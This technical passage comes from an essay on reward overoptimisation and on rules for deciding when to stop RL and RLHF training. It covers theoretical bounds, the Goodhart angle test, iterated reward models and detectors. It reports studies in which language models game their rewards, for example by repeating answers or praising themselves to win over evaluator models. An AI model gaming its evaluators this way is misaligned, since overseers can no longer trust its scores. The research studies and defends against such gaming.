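The corridor helps explain why. If the critic keeps the demonstrator's values, its estimates still assume that the system will stop after one changed action. It therefore values advancing from state 4 at 0.9, less than stopping, so the error at state 5 never spreads, even after a hundred rounds. Choi and colleagues prove a related result, in which a fixed critic's error reduces the guaranteed improvement only once, as long as the error stays bounded on every policy visited. But a fixed critic would also miss a real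 reward at the end of the corridor.

As another safeguard, Zhuang and colleagues accepted a new policy as the next reference only if its measured return had risen. Their success with many rounds therefore depended partly on outside information about performance. *Uni-O4* (2023) points out that this check requires frequent tests in the environment, and replaces them with estimates from recorded data.

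### A bound on the loss after k rounds

Theory can also show when extra rounds stop helping. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, considers policy iteration in which critic errors make each greedy step imperfect. Let ε be the largest average loss in any round from choosing imperfect actions, measured over the training situations by the value of one new action followed by the old policy. Let V_max be the largest possible value. After k rounds,

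average loss compared with the optimal policy ≤ C·ε/(1 − γ)² + γᵏ·V_max.

The first term comes from the critic's errors, and the second comes from the starting policy and shrinks in every round. The first term has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the policy can repeat a mistake at every step. It has another because mistakes from earlier rounds persist, although their effect fades by a factor of γ per round.

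The constant C measures how much more common a series of policies could make some situations than they were in the training data. C is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if no choice of actions can make any situation more common. In deterministic tasks, C can be infinite.

If γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01, V_max is 10 and C is 1, the error term is 0.01/0.01 = 1. The other term, 10 × 0.9ᵏ, falls to about 1 at round 22. The bound is then about 2, and further rounds cannot bring it below 1. If C were 20, the error term alone would equal the largest possible loss, so the bound would be useless.

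Scherrer also proves a version in which the errors from all rounds add up:

average loss ≤ C′·(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ·V_max.

The constant C′ can be finite when C is infinite. With C′ at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, each round adds 0.1 to the error term, so this bound has a lowest point, also at round 22. (Conservative policy iteration, which mixes in only a share of each new policy, can have a better constant but may need far more rounds.)

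Both calculations assume a constant error of 0.01 per round, but the error may grow if the policy moves away from the data. The last column below applies the first bound to errors that double every ten rounds.

| Rounds | First bound | Bound with added errors | First bound, growing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
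| 44 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 21.2 |

When the critic's errors grow over rounds, the bound reaches its lowest point earlier, at round 16. As the bound rises after that, the theorem guarantees less, though the policy isn't necessarily getting worse. A developer who can estimate these numbers has a reason to stop at a particular round, and can recalculate that round when the critic improves.

Even an ε of zero would guarantee progress only on the reward that training optimises, which may still be the wrong measure.

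### Retraining the critic on the latest policy

So far, the critic has learned only from the demonstrator's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers can collect new choices on the latest policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether doing so reduces exploitation.

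They started with a language model of 410 million parameters that had learned to follow instructions from examples. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, played the part of the human labellers. Each of the four rounds had three stages:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated labeller chose the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers trained a small reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices.
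3. They trained a policy against the small reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The large model's score served as the true reward. In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the starting model. When each round's policy restarted from that model, the true reward stayed positive at such distances by the fourth round. The gap between the proxy and the true reward narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and then the gains began to level off.

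Pooling the preference data from all rounds gave higher true rewards than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from every round, especially between 50 and 200 nats. However, pooling makes the reward model's training set grow with every round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

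The starting point for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model every time and training it against the improved reward model was the most reliable choice, although it discards the progress that the policy made in earlier rounds. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average true rewards no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

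Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design, and average scores did not show all of it. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and true rewards and found that, in every round, the mismatch grew again far from the starting model.

The same large model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the labels could not reflect the wrong standard. The experiment therefore shows that new data can correct noise and gaps in coverage, but it can't show what would happen if human labellers were mistaken, for instance by preferring confident but false answers.

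Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can even reinforce its errors. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and the policy's outputs then become the reward model's next training data. By the time retraining has corrected one overestimate, the policy may have moved to another region where the scores are unreliable. Ordinary training ignores the policy's effect on the future reward model.

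The problem appeared in a simulation with a known true reward, a narrow peak in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent examples, with five new ones added each round. The policy first approached the peak, then drifted away, even though the reward model kept learning from the true reward. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and larger networks could reduce it substantially.

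Their remedy lowers the training score of outputs that the reward model seems to overrate. One version estimates the overrating from the change between successive reward models, so the policy is penalized further for an answer whose score has just dropped after retraining. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, this version won 242 comparisons against ordinary retraining and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the simulated labeller's true preferences did better, winning 440 and losing 256.

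Other researchers update the critic more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates to the reward model during policy training and gives it information from the policy, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same weakness.

### Caps for fixed and refreshed critics

The parcel example shows how much refreshing the critic can change the best cap. With h = 0.5 and a fixed critic that scores the refund promise at 3, the average true value peaks at 0.25 after three rounds and falls to −0.56 after six. Suppose the company pauses after two rounds, when 1.7% of replies promise a refund. A sample of 1,000 replies would contain about 17 such promises, and staff who know the refund policy could label them without sending any to customers. If the new critic then gives all three replies their true values, four more rounds bring the average true value to 0.69,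 which makes six rounds much better than three.

Before training, the same sample would have contained only about one refund promise, and a critic could easily fail to learn from it. After six rounds with the old critic, three-quarters of replies would have been refund promises. Limiting how far the policy moves between critic refreshes is more useful here than limiting the total number of rounds, as long as each new critic covers what the latest policy does.

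If the developer can't collect new labels, the cap has to cover the whole run. The case for a cap of one round is strongest when the critic repeatedly evaluates new policies from the same recordings. If the developer keeps the demonstrator's values fixed, more small rounds may be worthwhile, but k·h still has to stay within the range where those values are reliable.

In Wolf and colleagues' best design, each round restarted from the original model, so the fourth policy had been through only one round of policy training, against a reward model that drew on four rounds of data. With this design, a cap on rounds would limit the quality of the critic but not the policy's distance from the demonstrator. To limit that distance, the developer would have to reduce the number of PPO steps in the final round from 6,000 or strengthen the penalty there.

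Labels are expensive, so a developer may have to choose between a few thorough checks and many small ones. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested random audits of a model's answers and found that, for the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties improved quality, while rare audits with severe ones barely changed it. This result favours spreading the labelling budget over many rounds.

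Refreshing helps least with rare disasters. An outcome that starts at one in a million takes at least five rounds of best-of-4 to reach about one in 1,000. Until then, a sample of 1,000 replies will probably contain no example for the labellers to correct, unless the developer adds some. For such outcomes, the developer still needs the cap based on Mᵏ, counted from the original policy across every refresh.

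## Stopping rules with a guarantee

A stopping rule, unlike a cap, can use measurements from training. Two such rules come with proofs. Conservative policy iteration stops when the gain from another round might be entirely estimation error. A geometric test from 2023 stops when further training might start to lower some true reward that resembles the proxy. Both rules, unlike the cap based on Mᵏ, depend on the reward as well as on how far the policy moves.

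### Conservative policy iteration

A full greedy step can make a policy worse if the critic's estimates are wrong in even a few situations. Mixing in a small share of the greedy policy is safer. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that the old policy's values predict a new policy's performance well when the two policies visit similar situations. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) worked out how large the share can be and when to stop.

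In their method, the developer chooses the situations in which practice episodes begin, called the restart distribution. The available gain from moving toward a candidate policy π′ is

G = average of A_π(s, a), over the situations s that π visits and the actions a that π′ would take there.

Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, R. They also assume a margin of error ε, meaning that the critic can always find a candidate whose G is within ε of the best possible. Each round then has four steps:

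1. Use the critic to find a nearly greedy candidate π′.
2. Run episodes from the restart distribution to estimate G to within ε/3. Call the estimate Ĝ.
3. If Ĝ is below 2ε/3, stop and keep the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in a share α = (1 − γ)(Ĝ − ε/3)/(4R) of π′ and begin the next round.

If the estimate Ĝ is at least 2ε/3, the true G is at least ε/3, so moving toward the candidate can improve the policy. If Ĝ is lower, the true G is below ε, and no policy has a G of 2ε or more.

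The step size comes from a lower bound on the improvement:

gain in average value ≥ α/(1 − γ) · (G − 2αR/(1 − γ)).

The G term is the benefit of taking the candidate's actions. The other term accounts for the unfamiliar situations those actions lead to, where G may be a poor measure of the benefit. This second term grows with α², so a small enough share always brings a net gain. The bound is highest at α = (1 − γ)G/(4R), where it equals G²/(8R). The developer knows only the estimate Ĝ, so step 4 uses Ĝ − ε/3, the lowest value G could have.

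Every round therefore raises the average value by at least ε²/(72R). The average can't exceed R, so training stops within 72R²/ε² rounds. An unlucky estimate could break the guarantee, but the developer can make this as unlikely as they like by running more episodes.

Small steps and a proven stopping point don't keep the system close to the demonstrator. With R at 1, γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, each round mixes in at most 2.5% of a new policy, and training ends within 7,200 rounds. But if all 7,200 rounds used the smallest step the formula allows, the original policy would end up making only about one decision in 400.

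The guaranteed improvement is an average over the restart distribution, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that performance from the real starting situations need not improve in every round. They recommend a fairly even restart distribution so that training doesn't overlook situations the current policy rarely visits. In the five-state corridor, for example, if the demonstrator always stops and every practice episode begins in state 1, no single change of action helps, so the test ends training before the first round. If episodes begin in all five states, some begin in state 5, where advancing is worth 10 instead of 1, and training goes ahead if ε is small enough.

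*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) describes the step size and stopping condition of conservative policy iteration as cautious in practice, and notes that the method has to store every policy it has mixed in. By Scherrer's bounds, with γ at 0.9, values of at most 1 and errors of 0.01, ordinary approximate policy iteration comes close to its guaranteed performance in about 46 rounds, while the limit for conservative policy iteration is 648,000 rounds. However, the guarantee for conservative policy iteration requires only that the restart distribution cover the situations an optimal policy visits, so it can hold in deterministic tasks where the ordinary bound is infinite.

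Developers can save time by fixing α at a value such as 0.1, which Scherrer says works well. But 0.1 is four times the largest α the original formula could allow at γ = 0.9, and the proof that every round improves the policy no longer applies.

### Accurate estimates of the wrong reward

Conservative policy iteration protects against errors in estimating the reward that training optimises, but that reward may still be the wrong one. In the parcel example, the greedy candidate always promises the customer a refund, and G is the difference between its score of 3 and the current average. There is only one decision, so γ can be 0. With ε at 0.3 and exact estimates, training stops when the average score passes 2.8, after about 75 rounds, far fewer than the limit of 7,200. By then, about 93% of replies promise a refund that the company doesn't owe, and the average true value has fallen from 0.10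 to −0.92.

A more accurate critic makes the outcome worse, because the test stops training near the critic's optimum and smaller errors let training get closer to that optimum. If ε is 0.03, training continues until more than 99% of replies promise a refund.

### Certified lower bounds for large problems

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that the guarantees for conservative policy iteration hold most reliably in tabular problems, where the critic stores a separate value for every situation and action. Large systems instead use a neural network or another function that has to generalise, and its errors can make policies oscillate or get worse. PPO, which descends from conservative policy iteration, has the same gap between theory and practice.

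Their remedy is a critic that never overestimates. In each round, the new estimate f has to satisfy two conditions for every situation and action:

- f is at least as high as the previous estimate.
- f is no higher than the expected next reward plus γ times f at the next step, following the current policy.

Applying the second condition repeatedly replaces more and more of the estimate with actual rewards, which proves that f can't exceed the policy's true value. The first condition ensures that this lower bound never decreases. Among the functions that meet both conditions, the method picks the one farthest from the previous estimate. The conservative version then chooses how much of the greedy policy to mix in by maximising a lower bound on the new policy's value.

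This bound measures improvement from the floor, because the old policy's true value is unknown. If a policy is worth 0.8 and its floor is 0.5, a round could reduce its value to 0.6 without breaking the guarantee. Eshwar and colleagues also prove that the distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k until it reaches a level set by the critic's error. That result assumes the critic can represent a floor close to the true values and that training keeps visiting the situations and actions an optimal policy uses.

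In an inventory problem and a 50-state chain, both with simple linear critics, the version with full greedy steps performed best on average. The conservative version was competitive, though its results varied more in the inventory problem. For five simulated robots, the researchers used neural networks and enforced the conditions with a penalty during training. The critic's estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, with small violations early on, so the floor was no longer guaranteed.

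The method has no separate stopping test and runs until it converges. It may stagnate if the critic's class of functions contains no higher estimate that meets the conditions. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as a necessary trade-off for avoiding harmful updates. But such a stop depends on what the critic can represent, and "harmful" here means lowering the reward that training optimises.

### The geometry of overoptimisation

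Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when that reward is only a proxy. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for every combination of situation and action:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the system is in situation s and takes action a at step t).

The number is the frequency of that combination, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of η for both the true reward and the proxy.

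The achievable occupancy measures form a convex region with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. For each reward, expected return increases fastest in a fixed direction within this region. The angle θ between the true reward's direction and the proxy's measures how much the two rewards disagree, ignoring the parts of each that can't affect which policy is better. When θ is 0°, they rank all policies identically.

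Suppose training starts inside the region and takes the steepest route up the proxy. At first, the route is a straight line in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too as long as θ is below 90°. Eventually the route meets a face of the region, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero, and it has to bend and follow the face. The new direction is further from the proxy's, and if it is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall.

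The optimisation path may change direction many times before it reaches the proxy's maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path turns further and further from the direction of the proxy reward. This explains why overoptimisation becomes more likely late in training. Overoptimisation isn't inevitable, because the true reward can keep rising after the path changes direction.

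### The angle test

A developer can measure the angle φ between the next step and the proxy's direction, since both are known. The true reward's direction is unknown, but it could be up to θ further away from the step. If φ + θ is more than 90°, the step would lower at least one possible true reward. In terms of quantities the developer can calculate, training should stop at the first step for which

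(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ × (size of the proxy),

where the size is the length of the proxy's vector. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this inequality reversed, but the theorem and its corollary have it the right way round.)

By the theorem, the inequality holds if and only if the old policy scores higher than the new one under some reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling along the route, as it does for steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the route.

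Suppose a company receives delivery questions and complaints equally often. Let x be the share of delivery questions that get a detailed answer instead of a brief one, and y the share of complaints that get an offer of credit instead of an apology. Every combination of x and y is possible, so the region is a square with sides of length 1. The system starts at (0.5, 0.5). Customer ratings give the proxy (1, 0.2), so detailed answers count five times as much as offers of credit.

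The steepest route goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.6), where every delivery question gets a detailed answer. After that, the ratings can rise only through more offers of credit, so the route turns straight up toward (1, 1). The proxy gains its full size, √1.04 or about 1.02, per unit of distance before the turn and only 0.2 after it.

If θ is 20°, the threshold is 1.02 × sin 20°, about 0.35, so training stops at (1, 0.6). If θ is 5°, the threshold is 0.09 and training continues to (1, 1). The decision changes when θ is about 11.3°. At 20°, the true weight on credit could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.61 times the weight on detailed answers. At 5°, it is between 0.11 and 0.29 times that weight, so more credit is certain to help.

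The table shows how several possible true rewards, each scaled to size 1, change along the route:

| Angle between true reward and proxy | Start | (1, 0.6) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°, with credit worth more than the ratings suggest | 0.69 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| 5°, with credit worth less | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 20°, with credit worth less | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 45°, with credit worth less | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

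### The cost of stopping early

With θ at 20°, stopping at (1, 0.6) avoids a possible loss of 0.06 but gives up a possible gain of 0.21. If every direction within 20° of the proxy were equally likely, continuing would raise the true reward in 78% of cases, and the average change across all cases would be a gain of 0.08. The test makes sense for a developer who cares about the worst case, but is a poor choice for one who wants the best average result.

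Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and tasks with random transitions. For each true reward, they created ten proxies by blending it in different proportions with another random reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. With the rule, when the correct angle was supplied, it never fell, except in 320 cases where numerical problems prevented the calculation.

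The 19.3% frequency depends on the method used to generate the tasks and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real training runs. The peak tended to come later when the proxy was closer to the true reward, though the correlation was modest. No single cap would have suited all the proxies.

The test often stopped training long before it needed to. These are the percentages of true reward lost under one of the two training methods, and the other method gave similar results:

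| Task | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Grids with rewards at the end | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Grids with a preferred path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |

Losses were generally smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In some runs the loss was negative, so stopping early left the system with more true reward. The researchers fitted a line to the cases in which the true reward would have fallen without the test. On that line, stopping early neither gained nor lost true reward when the fall would have been about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. The line accounted for less than a quarter of the variation, but it suggests that the test raises true reward mainly when overoptimisation would otherwise be severe.

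Karwowski and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss compared with the best policy for the true reward. For rewards of size 1, the limit is the width of the region minus the product of cos θ and the distance already moved. In the example with θ at 20°, the limit is 0.94, while the actual loss at (1, 0.6) can't exceed 0.21.

### Choosing the angle

If the developer sets θ too high, training stops too soon but the true reward never falls. If θ is too low, the result can be as bad as training with no test. Suppose the true reward is 45° from the proxy, as in the last row of the example, and the developer assumes 5°. Training continues to (1, 1) and loses 62% of the true reward gained before the bend. Assuming 12° would also be much too low, but training would stop at (1, 0.6). The harm from an underestimate depends on where the bends are, so it is hard to judge how much safety margin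 is enough.

The angle θ that Karwowski and colleagues use belongs to a family of measures for comparing rewards that *STARC* (2023) introduced. They suggest estimating it from the method and amount of data used to train the proxy, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. The parcel example shows how misleading such an estimate can be. For a single decision, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between scores and true values, with every possible reply counting equally. The scores are 0, 1 and 3 and the true values 0, 1 and −1, so the correlation is −0.65 and the angle is 131°. If the company checks a large sample of the starting policy's replies instead, the refund promise hardly counts because it is so rare. The correlation is then 0.92 and the angle only 24°.

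An angle of 131° would rule out any training, because even the first step of steepest ascent would lower the true reward. The re-centred penalised rounds in the parcel example still raised the average true value at first, because the refund promise started out so rare, whereas steepest ascent adds probability to that promise at once, however rare it is. For a language model, an angle that counts all replies equally would mostly measure agreement about gibberish that the model would never write.

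Commenters on the researchers' forum post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, raised related objections. One argued that the central problem is generalisation, not approximation. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people started farming snakes, and the number of dead snakes then bore no relation to what the British wanted. A bound on the angle assumes that the proxy stays approximately right, and that assumption failed in the snake example. Another commenter thought that reinforcement learning for language models was probably too unlike steepest ascent to draw direct conclusions. Both objections seem right to me about large models, though neither affects the theorem.

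*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that early stopping limits the available gain without distinguishing a policy that earned its reward from one that hacked it. The example of the two kinds of message supports this, because with θ at 20°, training stops at (1, 0.6) whether more credit would have helped customers or harmed the company.

### From angles to correlations

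Later work measures both the proxy's accuracy and the policy's movement relative to the starting policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r under that policy, and proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward. The bound is based on the proxy gain minus a penalty that depends on the χ² divergence, a measure of distance that rises steeply when rare outcomes become common. For a single decision, with each reward measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, it can take the form

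true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r, where χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

In the parcel example, r is 0.92. Converted back to the original units, the bound follows the true gain closely during re-centred penalised training:

| k·h | Guaranteed gain in true value | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

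A developer who stopped when the guaranteed gain began to fall would stop at the best row in the table. But the developer would have to know the correlation r, which depends almost entirely on the refund promise. More than a third of samples of 1,000 starting replies would contain no refund promise. In such a sample the correlation is 1, so the penalty disappears and a developer following this rule would never stop.

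The bound can also be too cautious. *Correlated Proxies* constructs a task in which another policy is better by both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. For larger tasks, it estimates the χ² divergence with a trained classifier, which is another possible source of error.

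### Using the test to request better data

When the angle test fails, a developer can pause training instead of ending it. Karwowski and colleagues outline a loop in which the developer pauses, uses expensive judgements of the true reward to improve the proxy, calculates a smaller θ, and resumes training once the next step passes the test. They prove that the loop ends at the best policy for the true reward if each new θ is a valid bound and the angles shrink toward zero.

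In the example with delivery questions and complaints, training would pause at (1, 0.6), where the only uncertainty is whether credit is worth offering. The company could then spend its whole labelling budget on complaints. If the new labels confirmed that credit helps and brought θ below the threshold, training would continue to (1, 1). If they gave credit a negative value, training would move back toward (1, 0).

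This uses labels more efficiently than refreshing the critic on a fixed schedule. But the proof assumes that the true reward can be identified exactly with enough labels. If the labellers share a mistaken standard, the calculated angle can shrink while the real one stays the same, and the test will then allow steps that lower the true reward.

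## Choosing when to stop in language-model training

The angle test needs an upper limit on θ, and nobody has a credible one for a large language model, so developers have to judge from other measurements whether further training still helps. Most studies of language models count gradient steps, and their counts often run into the hundreds because each step changes the policy much less than a full round of policy iteration.

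### The peak in true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a model moves away from its starting policy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored its answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

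Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

PPO: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects the damage from overoptimisation. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

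A small error in β moves the peak a long way. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400. If β is 0.25, it is at 4 nats, or about best-of-150. A developer who stopped at 6.25 nats when β was actually 0.25 would lose only about 6% of the best possible gain in average reward, because the curve is flat near its peak. But a rare harmful reply could become up to 1,400 times as common as at the start, instead of up to 150 times.

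The peak appeared only in the scores from the model that stood in for people. The proxy's own scores kept rising past the peak, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for those scores. A developer could pay for human judgements early in training, fit α and β to them, and extrapolate to estimate where the peak will be. This extrapolation fails if the model later learns an exploit that had no effect on the early scores.

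The KL divergence, in nats, at which the true reward peaks under one training method doesn't carry over to another. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimise. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a penalty made the true reward level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given divergence, so it worked much like early stopping. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings. Model size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence.

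*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula fitted well, though a simple quadratic in d did about equally well.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

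Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the true reward but could not say cleanly by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a formula from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and the policy can move K nats on average, then

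gain in average true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance. The other term limits how much it can gain from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about any other response. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ·√(2·log N), so no training method can gain more from the comparisons than this bound with N ≈ 2pM.

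Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. In best-of-n, divergence grows with log n, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

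The formula is more useful for adjusting a known stopping point than for finding one. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the upper bound stops rising at 8.7 nats (about best-of-16,000), while the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable stops rising at 2.0 nats (about best-of-20). Nobody can measure p directly, and the formula doesn't describe how quickly the true reward falls after the gains end. Retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers also changes the calculation, since Wolf and colleagues found less overoptimisation with each retraining.

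### Accuracy on held-out answers

When a task has an answer key, the developer can set some problems aside and stop training when accuracy on them falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show what can happen without such a check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that the same model, acting as evaluator, assigned to "Yes" when given a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?"

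At first this worked about as well as training with the answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer, or to state that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator then tended to accept the answer.

Stopping based on held-out accuracy would have avoided the collapse, but Rentschler and Roberts point out that it would not have fixed the evaluator's weakness. They tried averaging the scores of four evaluators, three of which were different models that did not change during training. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

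Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% largely prevented the collapse. A developer with a few hundred known answers might therefore do better to use some of them in training than to save them all for deciding when to stop. Neither use helps with the tasks the method was meant for, which have no answer key.

Held-out scores also fluctuate, so a rule that stops at the first fall would end many healthy runs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose stopping after two consecutive falls and keeping the best saved version of the model. They compared this rule with others in a simulation of a shared computing platform, where 80% of the jobs used RLHF:

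| Stopping rule | Runs with reward hacking that it stopped | Other jobs that it wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| A fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

The fixed stopping point is an iteration cap, and it does badly because it stops every RLHF run at the same point. Zhang and colleagues simulated the training curves rather than training real models. They made the held-out score peak and then fall in hacking runs, and rise to the end, apart from noise, in healthy ones. The 99.3% therefore measures how well the rule works when the held-out score is noisy but right on average, not how often a real held-out score would reveal hacking.

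The simulation is more informative about how often to check. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation when it checked after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it checked after every 30%, because few runs had time for two falls. Late detection wastes computation but need not harm the final model, since the developer can return to the best saved version. If the model can do damage while it trains, however, returning to a saved version would not undo that damage.

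### Independent judges

For open-ended tasks, developers often ask another language model to judge the results, but this judge can share the training judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an experiment in rubric-based training, where a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The researchers added a second judge that gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a particular feature, such as praising itself, which let them track quality and exploitation separately.

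A model trained to follow instructions scored 33.3 on a strict instruction-following test, but only 23.7 when its training included a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where another language model compares answers in pairs, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have had no reason to stop training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored some of the habits that the bonus encouraged.

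### Outliers in the reward model

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for reward hacking in a reward model's internal representations. They train the reward model to compress each answer into 128 or 256 numbers, keeping only what helps predict human preferences. Answers from the starting policy form a cluster in this space. The method measures each new answer's distance from the cluster's centre, adjusted for the cluster's spread in each direction. It flags an answer if an ordinary answer would fall that far out less than 1% of the time. A rising share of flagged answers is the signal to stop training.

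Stopping on this signal substantially improved the results of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4. It also outperformed a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues argue that the penalty restricts useful changes to the policy along with harmful ones, whereas the detector restricts nothing until outliers appear.

The evidence that outliers are hacked answers also comes from GPT-4, which labelled an answer as hacked if it was very repetitive, too cautious or off the subject. A confident falsehood, such as a short, polite promise of a refund in the parcel example, would pass all three tests and might lie close to ordinary replies in the compressed space. The method can also wrongly flag answers that are unusual because they are better than anything the starting policy wrote. The researchers didn't find the outlier pattern in standard reward models, so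 a developer would have to train the compressed one, even if only as a monitor.

### Choosing n for best-of-n

None of these signals comes with a guarantee that the trained policy is better than the original. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, provide one for best-of-n. Because rounds of best-of-4 compound, choosing n is much like choosing a number of rounds. The developer needs a log with one answer from the original policy per prompt and a measurement of each answer's true reward. The method then works as follows:

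1. For each logged answer, sample other answers to the same prompt and estimate the share p that score lower with the critic.
2. Calculate how much more likely best-of-n would make the logged answer, which is about n·pⁿ⁻¹ for a rare one.
3. Predict the average true reward under best-of-n with a second model, and use the logged rewards, weighted by the factors from step 2, to correct the prediction.
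4. For each candidate n, estimate the gain over n = 1 and a lower confidence bound on it, with an allowance for testing several candidates at once.
5. Choose the n with the highest lower bound. If no bound is above zero, use n = 1.

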